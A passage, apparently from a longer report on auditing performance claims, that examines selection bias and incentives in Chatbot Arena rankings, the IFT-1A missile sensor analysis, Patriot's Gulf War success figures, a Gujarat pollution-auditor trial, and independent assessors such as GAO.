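| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 20 |

The inflation grows quickly over the first few versions and slowly after that. A model sixteen points ahead wins only about 52 percent of votes, but that lead can move it up several places where many models have similar scores.

In practice, a developer tests several versions in the hope that some are better. If some are, picking the highest scorer brings a real gain as well as an illusory one. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the standard error is still 8. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 8²), or 17 points, and the highest of ten will on average be 26 points above the group's true average. About 78 percent of that gain (15² ÷ 17²) is real, or roughly 20 points, and the other 6 are luck. With 27 versions, the gain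 is 34 points, of which about 26 are real.

The published score does not show how much of the gain is real and how much is luck. If the developer enters the winner again and counts only the new votes, the part due to luck disappears on average and the real part remains, because the earlier luck does not affect the new votes.

### One-third of a flight's signals

Selection can also happen within a single test, when analysts choose which part of the recording to use. On 24 June 1997 a rocket carried an infrared sensor made by Boeing above the atmosphere to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys. The flight, Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), was an early experiment for an interceptor that would have to pick out a warhead before colliding with it. Shortly before the launch, officials decided to also test whether software written by TRW, Boeing's subcontractor, could tell the warhead from the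 decoys.

TRW ran the software on the ground afterwards. The software compared each object's signal with reference data on how the object should look, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. The contractors reported in August that the software had succeeded. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) reconstructs what they told the programme office in writing and when.

| Date | What the contractors reported |
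|---|---|
| 13 August 1997 | The sensor detected the targets, and the software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys |
| 22 August 1997 | The test was a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent", but it ran too warm, its power supply was noisy, it raised many false alarms, and the rocket's slow turning lost data |
| 11 December 1997 | The sensor was less likely to detect targets than expected, its calibration in flight was inconsistent, and the software's ranking of one object rose significantly near the end |
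| 1 April 1998 | The software's success rested on about one-third of the target signals and the matching part of the reference data, and a module for filling gaps in the signals had failed |

The programme office waited more than seven months for a written statement that the claim was based on a third of the signals. Officials told GAO that the contractors had explained all the problems orally in late August 1997, but neither side could produce a record of that explanation.

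The word "excellent" overstated the performance of a sensor whose false alarms exceeded Boeing's own limit by more than 200 to 1. Boeing defended the description by saying that the sensor had produced useful data at temperatures 20 to 30 percent higher than intended, and that Boeing knew of no other sensor that could. Experts whom GAO hired from Utah State University found that the sensor still worked despite the poor cooling, which had shortened its detection range by about 7 percent. They blamed most of the false alarms on the power supply.

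TRW's analysis used 17 of the about 54 seconds of signals that Boeing reported collecting. Leaving out the other two-thirds was less serious than it sounds, because most of the omitted signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was still fluctuating. *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007), a later inquiry for the Pentagon, found general agreement that this early data was too poor to be of much use.

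The serious dispute is about the last few seconds, which Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, alleged the company had left out because the software had by then selected a decoy. An expert panel said TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that several of the omitted seconds came before that. Boeing said the images had begun to blur as the sensor flew past the objects. GAO could not confirm that this explained everything left out.

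The addendum of April 1998 included a few more of the omitted seconds of data. A decoy rose in the ranking during those seconds, though the mock warhead stayed first. Air Force researchers who examined the raw data for Godfrey found about seven usable seconds after the original 17, while some critics put the number as high as 11. The software ranked the warhead first throughout the seven seconds, but the probability it gave to one decoy increased significantly near the end. Two members of the panel argued that this didn't matter because an interceptor would already have chosen its target. A retired TRW scientist thought the rise was only an effect of the objects moving quickly across the sensor's view.

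The omitted seconds would have made the result less impressive, because a buyer would want to know that a decoy was gaining on the warhead when the usable data ended, but the evidence does not show that they would have reversed it. Even a complete analysis would have covered only one flight with one mock warhead, and a random choice among the nine objects would have had a one-in-nine chance of being right.

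The contractors had also shortened the analysis after their first attempt. Godfrey found that the simulations behind the report of 13 August spanned 47 seconds of the flight, and those behind the report of 22 August only 23. The contractors said that the faulty gap-filling module had distorted the longer version. Godfrey considered this explanation mostly plausible, and it may well be true. But analysts who can change the time period after seeing a result can try several analyses and report the one that works, much like the developer with ten chatbots.

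### Reviewers who started from the contractors' selection

Schwartz's dispute with TRW began before the flight. TRW hired her in September 1995, according to GAO's companion report of the same date, and five months later she reported that a planned addition to the software could not extract the information it needed from the signals. She demanded that the company tell its customers. TRW fired her in March 1996, and in April she sued it under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraudulent claims against the US government and share in any money recovered. TRW removed the addition that October, saying it needed more computing power than the interceptor had. Schwartz later extended her lawsuit to the claims about IFT-1A.

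The Justice Department relied mainly on two technical reviews when deciding whether to join the lawsuit. Neither review tested the software on the full flight data.

Nichols Research, a support contractor to the programme office, ran the software on 48 simulated attacks and found that it met Boeing's requirements in 45 of them, or 94 percent. But the simulated decoys were simpler than those on IFT-1A, and Nichols had given the software perfect knowledge of how every object would look. Nichols had also planned to use the real signals, which its engineers already had. The engineers told GAO that the work would take two weeks once they had some further information, but Nichols never did it, citing limited resources.

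A criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the Pentagon asked a standing advisory group, the Phase One Engineering Team, for another review. Five scientists from three federally funded research centres reported in January 1999 that the software was well designed and worked properly. They had written their own version of its main functions, which gave essentially the same results as TRW's.

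The panel checked TRW's calculations but could not check its choice of data. It used the same third of the signals, after both Boeing and TRW had processed them, and built its reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. A panel member told GAO that this was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data. But ruling out tampering does not rule out biased selection, because the selected signals could all be genuine.

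The panel did call the software fragile, because it was unlikely to work well unless the reference data closely matched what the sensor detected. Godfrey later cleared the panel's two members from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory of research misconduct, but thought they should have discussed the sensor's problems and could have analysed the extra seven seconds. Officials of two scientific societies told GAO that the panel's members were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the programme.

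### What GAO concluded about IFT-1A

GAO concluded that the contractors had disclosed the key results and limitations to the programme office by April 1998. It criticised their use of undefined words such as "success" and "excellent", which readers could interpret differently. It found that neither Nichols nor the panel had definitively proved or disproved TRW's central technical claim, and it did not rerun the analysis itself because it lacked the engineers and computers. GAO therefore wrote that it could not "attest to the accuracy of TRW's discrimination claims".

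The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO had found no fraud. That is accurate but easy to misread, because GAO had not set out to determine whether there was fraud. Ghoshroy (2005), a technical analyst on the GAO team, wrote to Congress that the original question had been whether TRW or others had falsified or covered up data. He accused GAO of replacing it with a question about disclosure in order to protect the contractors. GAO (2006) denied this. Its head, David Walker, explained that GAO avoids ruling on matters before a court and that three internal reviews had not substantiated Ghoshroy's charges. He admitted that GAO had explained the change badly to the members of Congress who requested the work. He also wrote that it "was not our objective to exonerate or not exonerate the contractor", though no concrete evidence of false claims had come to GAO's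 attention.

The new question was much easier for the contractors to satisfy, whatever the reason for the change. A company can disclose every limitation to the office that manages its contract while everyone else hears only the claim. The deputy manager of the office in this case told GAO that it had not specifically passed the problems on to others in the Defense Department. Godfrey found that successive directors of the missile-defence agency had said IFT-1A demonstrated the ability to tell warheads from decoys. He judged such statements "overly broad" and found that the data did not fully support them.

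The next three interception attempts did not settle the matter, because they used only the mock warhead and one large balloon. The Pentagon had planned nine objects for the first two, but an outside panel advised officials to first prove that the interceptor could hit a simple target. By then Boeing, now in charge of the whole system, had chosen Raytheon's interceptor over its own, which is why in 2002 the contractors called GAO's findings irrelevant. Schwartz's lawsuit ended in 2003, partly because the Pentagon refused to release classified documents, so no court ruled on whether her allegations were true.

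### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. A version of it ranked second on Chatbot Arena with 1417 points, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison first reported this as the released model's rank, then corrected himself. He had missed that Meta's announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version".

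LMArena, which ran the site, published more than 2,000 of the paired comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised for human preference. According to The Decoder (2025), the customised version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena ranked the version that people could download, it came below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* gave its rank as 32nd.

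Luck in the voting cannot plausibly explain such a fall. Meta had optimised the experimental version for human preference, and visitors preferred it, so fresh votes would probably have confirmed its high score. The gain reflected what visitors liked, but it came from a different model than the one Meta released, much as OpenAI's best o3 results came from a version it never sold.

### Twenty-seven private versions

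Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested as many as 27 versions on Chatbot Arena in the month before the launch. The paper examined about two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few developers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, could test many versions at once and withhold the scores they did not like. The developers of most other models did not have the same opportunity, and some did not know it existed.

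In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, far more than the 12 points that luck alone would add, as calculated above. If the simulated scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation must have been about 65 points, eight times the error from 2,000 votes. A spread that wide would come mostly from real differences between the versions. How much a developer gains from testing several versions depends on how much they differ, which outsiders cannot know while the scores stay private. Testing 27 versions could have raised Meta's best score by 16 points through luck alone, or by much more, mostly because some versions were better than others.

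Private testing also gives a developer data. Every vote comes with a question that a real visitor asked, and a developer can train on those questions. Singh and colleagues estimated the shares as follows:

| Recipient | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| Other developers of closed models | 21.8% |
| 83 models with downloadable weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

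Part of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. On some days, OpenAI and Google each had models in up to 34 percent of comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures to measure how much the data helped. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Training on Arena data can therefore greatly improve performance on Arena-like questions, though the experiment does not show whether Google or OpenAI did so, or how much it contributed to their positions.

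The site also stopped showing many models without announcing it. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as effectively removed, but the site's official list of retired models included only 47. These removals can distort the remaining models' scores, because the scoring method compares two models partly through their results against shared opponents. That comparison becomes less reliable when those opponents disappear and the questions change.

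Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and had complained to the organisers that those models appeared too rarely. They disclosed this and some private entries that Cohere had made for the study. Their stake in the leaderboard is a reason to check the numbers, but the count of Meta's versions does not depend on anyone's opinion of the leaderboard.

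### The organisers' reply and the new rules

LMArena rejected the study's conclusions. According to The Decoder, it described private testing as a legitimate way to find the version that users like best, and said that if this helped developers serve millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said its rules for such testing dated from March 2024. It promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, and to mark retired models clearly.

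LMArena also argued that the bias from picking the best score "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. This is true of the bias that comes from luck. If a score is 16 points too high after 2,000 votes and the site adds 6,000 fresh ones, the average over all 8,000 is only 4 points too high. But LMArena had been announcing these models' scores once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. A launch-day score could therefore be the full 16 points too high, just when journalists and buyers were paying the most attention. New votes also don't remove the advantage of a version tuned to visitors' tastes.

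The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the current version, last updated on 30 April 2026, a score published before a model's release counts as preliminary. The developer must make the model public within two weeks and confirm in writing that it is identical to the one tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until the site can re-evaluate it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires the developer to keep the model available to the site for at least 30 days.

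These rules would have caught the Llama 4 substitution. They are less useful against picking the best of several versions, because a developer can test 27, choose the one with the highest score, and truthfully confirm that it is releasing that version.

### Choosing the benchmarks and rivals for a launch

When a developer announces a model, it chooses which benchmarks to show and which competitors to include. Suppose two models are equally good overall and each is equally likely to lead on any of 20 independent benchmarks. Each developer has a better than 99 percent chance of leading on at least five, which is enough to make an impressive chart even if every number is correct.

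The choice of which rivals to compare against has a similar effect. In its announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta said that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available and ranked above even the experimental version of Maverick on Chatbot Arena. Meta also previewed a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an early version outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on multiple benchmarks but fell behind OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing Behemoth only with the weaker group can fairly be defended, because the three models that beat it were reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer, and Meta had not yet released one. But a customer choosing the best available model would still have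 needed to see all six comparisons.

The choice between two versions of a benchmark can matter just as much. In Cognition's October 2026 comparison, SWE-2 ranked third of six models on the older version of FrontierCode and last on the newer one. A seller who quoted only the older result would have been accurate, but buyers would have had a very different impression of the model than if they had seen both.

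Developers sometimes have good reasons to drop a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published its reasons and examples, so outsiders could judge the decision for themselves. A developer that drops a benchmark without explanation deserves more suspicion, especially if a competitor has just taken the lead on it. Readers can check for dropped benchmarks by comparing the developer's last two or three launch announcements.

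### Deciding and recording before the result is known

The oldest remedy is to write down the plan before the test. Many medical journals refuse to publish a clinical trial unless its organisers registered it, with its main outcome, before enrolling the first patient. An AI developer would similarly file a plan with a third party before running any tests. The plan would list the model version, the benchmarks, the scoring rule, the number of tries and the rival models to be compared. Readers could then check the announcement against the plan for missing results.

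For IFT-1A, the contractors could have agreed to analyse all signals from the moment the sensor's temperature settled until the images blurred or objects began leaving its view. According to Godfrey, this rule would have included the seven disputed seconds. It would also have protected the contractors, because nobody could have accused them of stopping when a decoy began to rise.

A test plan does little good if the tester can abandon it. Boeing set numerical requirements for IFT-1A in advance but waived most of them before the flight because it already knew about some of the sensor's faults. That was defensible for an experiment, but Boeing still reported some results against those requirements afterwards, including a claim that the sensor had exceeded its required detection range. Its own chief scientist said the flight was not a suitable test of that. Plans do have to change when equipment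 fails, so the tester should report both the planned analysis and the new one and explain the difference.

Advance registration also fails if the developer has already seen the result. A missile flight is expensive and hard to hide, but a company can run a benchmark a hundred times on its own computers before registering the next run. A complete register therefore needs a gatekeeper that handles every run. Chatbot Arena could keep such a register because the voting takes place on its site. When anyone can download a benchmark, outsiders have to trust the developer's logs, and someone has to decide whether a small change to the prompt counts as a new version. Records can have gaps even for large objects that have been bought and counted, as when the Army's first Patriot assessment left some 22 missiles unexplained.

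Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish the score of every version tested, with no right to withdraw any, and to set a strict public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. A developer that tested three equally good versions would gain an average of 7 points from luck, compared with 16 points for one that tested 27. Developers could still test 27 versions over several months, three at a time, so the limit works only together with full publication. But full publication would reveal unfinished products to competitors, and some developers might stop submitting models. Singh and colleagues accepted that there are valid reasons for private testing.

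If the number of versions is public but their scores are not, a reader can only roughly estimate how much luck raised the best score and subtract it. Subtracting 16 points from the best of 27 is right if all the versions were equally good. In the earlier example, where the versions' true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the right correction was only about 8 points.

A held-out test, whose problems the developer has never seen, removes much of the guesswork if somebody else runs it once on the released model and publishes the result whatever it is. The developer then cannot train on the problems or pick the luckiest of several results. The protection weakens with repeated use. On a hidden test of 500 problems, a developer with ten equally good versions of a model, each solving about half, could gain up to three percentage points by submitting them all and announcing the best score.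 The developer also learns a little from each score about what does well on the hidden problems. The tester can limit both effects by allowing few submissions and replacing the problems from time to time, but replacing them is expensive because experts need a long time to write good ones.

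## Tracing who produced the number and what they stood to gain

The people who decide which attempts count, how to score them and which results to publish often gain from a high success rate. An auditor therefore traces a figure back through everyone who handled it and asks what each of them stood to gain or lose. Some people overstate figures on purpose, but incentives can also inflate a figure that everyone reports honestly, because people tend to recheck disappointing results but not pleasing ones.

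Suppose a missile battery engages 100 targets and stops 50, and that the first reports are wrong 20 percent of the time in both directions. Ten successes are recorded as failures and ten failures as successes, so the reported total of 50 is correct only because the errors happen to cancel. Staff then recheck every reported failure but none of the reported successes, and correct the ten errors they find. The reported success rate rises to 60 percent, even though every correction was accurate and nobody lied.

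### How Patriot's caveats disappeared

Patriot's wartime success rate began with crews reading "probable kill" on their screens. It then passed through the command in Riyadh and the Pentagon to the president. Hildreth collected the official statements chronologically, so readers can see where officials dropped their caution.

On 20 January 1991 Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams stressed three times that his account of an attack on Dhahran was preliminary. A few questions later he said it showed that Patriot was "a very effective system". On 25 January Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly, another Pentagon briefer, said it was very hard to tell what had happened even hours after an attack, and that in some cases nobody would ever know. He credited Patriots with destroying 18 of the 34 Scuds launched up to that day, and said seven others had come down and caused some damage.

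Within a week, officials were giving the rate as 33 out of 33, but they used three different verbs to describe it. Pentagon slides of 30 January showed 33 Scuds "intercepted". General Schwarzkopf said the same day that Patriots had "destroyed" them, and Kelly said the next day that they had "hit" them. Schwarzkopf's own command had explained on 26 January that a Patriot can hit a Scud and leave its warhead intact.

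At least 13 of the 33 engagements must have been over Israel, because by the command's own counts at most 20 were over Saudi Arabia. When reporters asked about particular attacks on Israel, the American briefers usually told them to ask the Israelis. On 27 January Schwarzkopf had said that, according to preliminary reports, Patriots had killed all five Scuds in the latest attack on Israel. Those five were presumably among the 33 he cited three days later, when he no longer called the reports preliminary.

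President Bush gave the figure of 41 out of 42 on 15 February, at the Raytheon factory in Massachusetts that made the missile. He told the workers that the critics had been wrong and that Patriot was "proof positive that missile defense works". Nineteen months later, The Christian Science Monitor opened a sceptical article with his figure but left out his caveat about incomplete destruction.

In his State of the Union address on 29 January, Bush praised Patriot and then announced new orders for the Strategic Defense Initiative, as Hildreth and Paul Zinsmeister describe in *The Patriot Air Defense System* (1991). On 21 February Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, answering a senator's question about that programme, said that combat had proved Patriot's effectiveness. According to Hildreth, the Army analysis behind the government's official view did not reach Cheney until a few months after the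 war. Patriot's reputation also helped to justify requests for money to improve it, for a larger missile-defence budget and for a limited defence of the United States itself. An interim report to Congress in July was more cautious, saying only that "preliminary indications" were that Patriot had intercepted most of the Scuds within its reach.

The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) concluded that statements by the administration and Raytheon had misled Congress and the public, but that many of the speakers, including Bush and Schwarzkopf, probably did not know the claims were false. It attributed the first errors mainly to the confusion of war, misleading computer signals and poor searches for damage on the ground. What people knew is hard to prove, but the committee's judgement fits the record, and a president who receives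 a single number cannot see how many doubts his staff removed from it.

### The manufacturer's part in the assessment

After the war, when the Army had time to check the claim properly, it gave the job to nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices, and to Raytheon staff. The House Committee on Government Operations described a team with no members from outside the Army and Raytheon. It found that between three and nine Raytheon employees usually supported the post-war study, and that about 12 had helped the Army analyse the missile's performance in Saudi Arabia and Israel. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis of Patriot's performance.

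The fee was small for a company of Raytheon's size. Raytheon had more to gain from selling missiles, and a company spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that Patriot was "very, very important" to its finances. The Army had a good reason to involve Raytheon, whose engineers understood the radar data better than almost anyone. But the engineers could have explained the data to an outside group that did the scoring. Instead, the Army put them on a team whose other members also wanted the missile to succeed.

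Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified that representatives of Raytheon and the US Army took part in an Israeli study of the Patriot interceptors during the war. The study found that Patriot could not tell warheads from debris and that its fuse worked poorly at high closing speeds. Israeli officers credited the missile with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two others. The figure of 45 out of 47 that the Army gave Congress in March 1991 did not reflect these findings.

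None of this proves that the Army's scorers cheated. Hildreth found one engagement that they could have counted as a success under their own rules but scored as a failure. He also pointed out that they expected Patriot to destroy Scuds because it had done well in tests before the war. A scorer with that expectation can honestly read an ambiguous record as a kill.

The Army redid its evaluation after outsiders with a reason to check it, the House subcommittee's staff, began investigating. Programme officials told GAO that they had noticed the weaknesses themselves and so had not sent their February 1992 assessment to Army headquarters for approval as planned. They had also sent a team to Israel to resolve the wide differences between the two countries' assessments. The officials may well have had their own doubts, but by then a year had passed since the war.

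Raytheon also defended Patriot by a different measure. Robert Stein, one of its managers, wrote that the war proved the missile's success because the coalition had held together and Israel had stayed out of the fighting. Patriot may have helped with both by reassuring people, but it could have done so without destroying a single warhead, so the argument does not support any particular interception rate.

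### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

The Patriot case cannot show how much the assessors' interests changed the result, because no independent team scored the same engagements with the same access. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

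Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost an auditor about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

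The experiment covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them, chosen at random, under the ordinary system. For the others, they made four changes:

- They assigned the auditors at random, so a factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
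- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made unannounced checks at factories under the ordinary system. The table gives the share of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys that fell just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it.

| Arrangement | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
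|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, common fund and repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 7 percent of factories as over the limit for this pollutant, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 readings in every 100 as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that to about five. Some false reporting remained, as the second row of the table shows.

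Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, so better auditors could not explain the change. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements, which differed in who hired the firm and who might check its work. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new arrangement.

Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the ordinary system (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the readings). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the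 fall is less certain than the change in reporting because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show what changing the source of payment would have done alone. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but Duflo and colleagues had not randomised its timing. They doubted higher fees would have worked without the repeat checks, because auditors could have kept the extra money. Most of the factories made textiles, and many of the auditors had been inventing data, whereas an AI evaluator who actually runs the tests would probably distort the results much less. The trial is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its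 size.

Gujarat later adopted parts of the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes 2015 guidelines that require random assignment, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* mentions a predetermined fee. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network, and 3ie helped fund the trial, so both organizations had a reason to advertise its influence. Readers can check the claim against the regulator's guidelines.

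### Who gains from a high or a low AI score

A developer with a high score can charge more for its model, raise money on better terms and recruit more easily. If it plans to sell shares to the public, the score helps support the share price, which also benefits investors and employees who own shares. Cloud companies and chipmakers benefit from any result that increases demand for computing power. A benchmark's makers, by contrast, want leading developers to use it, and they get more attention if current models score poorly on it.

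Low scores are valuable to a developer when a test measures a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Several developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model passes a set threshold, which can delay a release or make it more expensive. Laws can create the same incentive. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the developer can argue that the model doesn't pose the risks those duties address. A developer making that argument would want its model to score low.

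The factories in Gujarat were in a similar position because they needed readings below a limit. A tester can understate a model's capability without falsifying data, by giving the model little time, poor tools or a weak prompt, or by testing a version that refuses dangerous requests and counting each refusal as a lack of ability. The number of tries also matters. If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous task in a single try, an attacker with ten independent tries has a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

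A company may want a high score in its launch announcement and a low one in its safety report. An auditor can compare the model version, tools, computing power and number of tries reported in each. If the advertised score came from the best settings and the safety score from ordinary ones, the safety test probably understates what the model can do. A high score in the safety report can also benefit the company and the evaluator, because a frightening result makes the model sound powerful and brings attention to the evaluator who found it.

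### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI published its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score. Some mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about the funding. In January 2025 Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted the organisation should have been more open. He said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch.

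OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 of them to check for an unfair advantage. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which kinds of problem to prepare for.

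If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily make its scores on the set of 50 and on the other 250 differ by up to 13 percentage points, so a smaller advantage would probably go unnoticed.

Epoch AI later tested the released o3 and published a score far below the one OpenAI had announced, which is some evidence that OpenAI's money did not control Epoch's findings. A result deserves extra weight when it displeases the organisation that paid for it. The count by Bomber Command's own scientists, which was lower than Butt's, deserved extra weight for the same reason.

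Evaluators can depend on a developer for access as well as money. Before a release, the developer decides which outsiders may test a model, for how long, and what they may publish. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not get access to the next model, much as a strict auditor in Gujarat might not have been hired again. The evaluator can understand this without any threat from the developer. Readers should look for the source of funding and the terms of access, including whether the developer could read or change the report before publication.

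### Reputation, customers and rivals

Other pressures discourage inflated claims. A business that buys access to an AI model can try it on its own work the same day and will notice if it performs much worse than advertised. Rivals have the skill to find a flaw and a reason to publish it, as when Cohere's researchers criticised private testing on Chatbot Arena.

Reputation is less dependable because its effect depends on who chooses the auditor. A factory owner in Gujarat who wanted a clean report would look for an auditor known to be lenient. Even there, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also noted that auditors have more to lose when there are few of them, but that recent American experience suggested this was not enough without official oversight.

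These pressures are weakest for unreleased models and for tests too dangerous to publish, because customers and rivals can't repeat the tests. They can also come too late. A company may close a funding round based on a score that outsiders disprove a month later. And rivals have little reason to expose a practice they all share, such as leaving out inconvenient problems.

### What a motive can and cannot show

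Nearly everyone who publishes a capability figure gains from it somehow, including many critics, so readers who rejected every claim with a motive behind it would reject almost all the true ones. At the hearing in April 1992, Patriot's defenders used charts and tapes from Raytheon to argue that a Scud could travel 35 metres between two frames of video. Raytheon had an obvious interest in the argument, but anyone who knew the missile's speed could check the distance.

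A seller's strong motive to make a claim can leave it worthless as evidence, but the motive alone cannot make the claim less likely to be true than it was before the seller made it. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a system performs as well as its seller will say. If the seller always makes the claim when it is true, but only one time in five when it is false, hearing it raises the chance to 83 percent. If the seller would make the claim either way, the chance stays at 50 percent. Lowering it further takes other evidence, such as a scoring rule that changed after the results came in or an independent test that failed to repeat them.

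## Setting up an assessor that can contradict the seller

An independent check on a claim needs an assessor who can see the records, report a failure without losing the job, and reach the people paying for the system. The United States has two long-established assessors of this kind for weapons. GAO audits the Pentagon for Congress. DOT&E sits inside the Pentagon but outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, which buy the weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E sharply in May 2025, and the results show which parts of its design were weak.

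### How GAO works

According to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*, the agency's auditors take on work when a congressional committee requests it or when a law or committee report requires it. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves for 15 years, longer than any president. According to *The changing of GAO’s guard*, by the ethics watchdog group CREW, a commission recommends at least three people for the job, the president nominates one, and the Senate votes on the nominee. After that, only Congress can remove the comptroller general, so a president cannot dismiss the person who audits his departments.

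An assessor's independence is weaker when its head's term ends. Gene Dodaro's term as head of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ended on 29 December 2025, during what Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) called a clash with the White House. President Trump gets to nominate his successor. Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head.

Congress funds GAO, so the Pentagon can't cut its budget, but Congress can. FedScoop reports that GAO avoided a proposed 40 percent cut but lost almost 200 employees after the funding fights of 2025.

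GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a typical audit, compares the Pentagon's testing policies with practices GAO had found at leading companies, such as involving testers early. The auditors read the policies, visited a main test organisation in each service, examined documents from eight weapons programmes, and interviewed officials to check what they had read. They then sent a draft to the Pentagon, which agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO kept all 13. The published report describes these steps and records the Pentagon's reply, so readers can see where the two sides differ. Readers could not do this with the Army's studies of Patriot because those were secret.

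GAO has a legal right to see federal agencies' records, but it does not run weapons tests and cannot stop a purchase. If nobody recorded what happened, as with most Patriot engagements, it can only report that the evidence is missing. Agencies can also ignore its advice. GAO's website, which tracks what happens to each recommendation, still listed one about F-35 fighter production as open although the Pentagon had agreed with it. Sen. Elizabeth Warren and Rep. Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August 2026 that the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 testing recommendations GAO had made eight months earlier (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

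Thorough audits are slow. GAO's findings on Desert Storm came five to six years after the war. By then the Pentagon had already used the disputed success rates to support its budget plans. GAO's audit of testing policies took from August 2023 to December 2025. A month before the audit came out, Hegseth ordered an overhaul of weapons buying that included less test oversight. GAO could not assess his changes because it had sent its draft to the Pentagon months earlier. A narrower audit can be much faster, as when GAO examined the cuts at DOT&E between January and June 2026.

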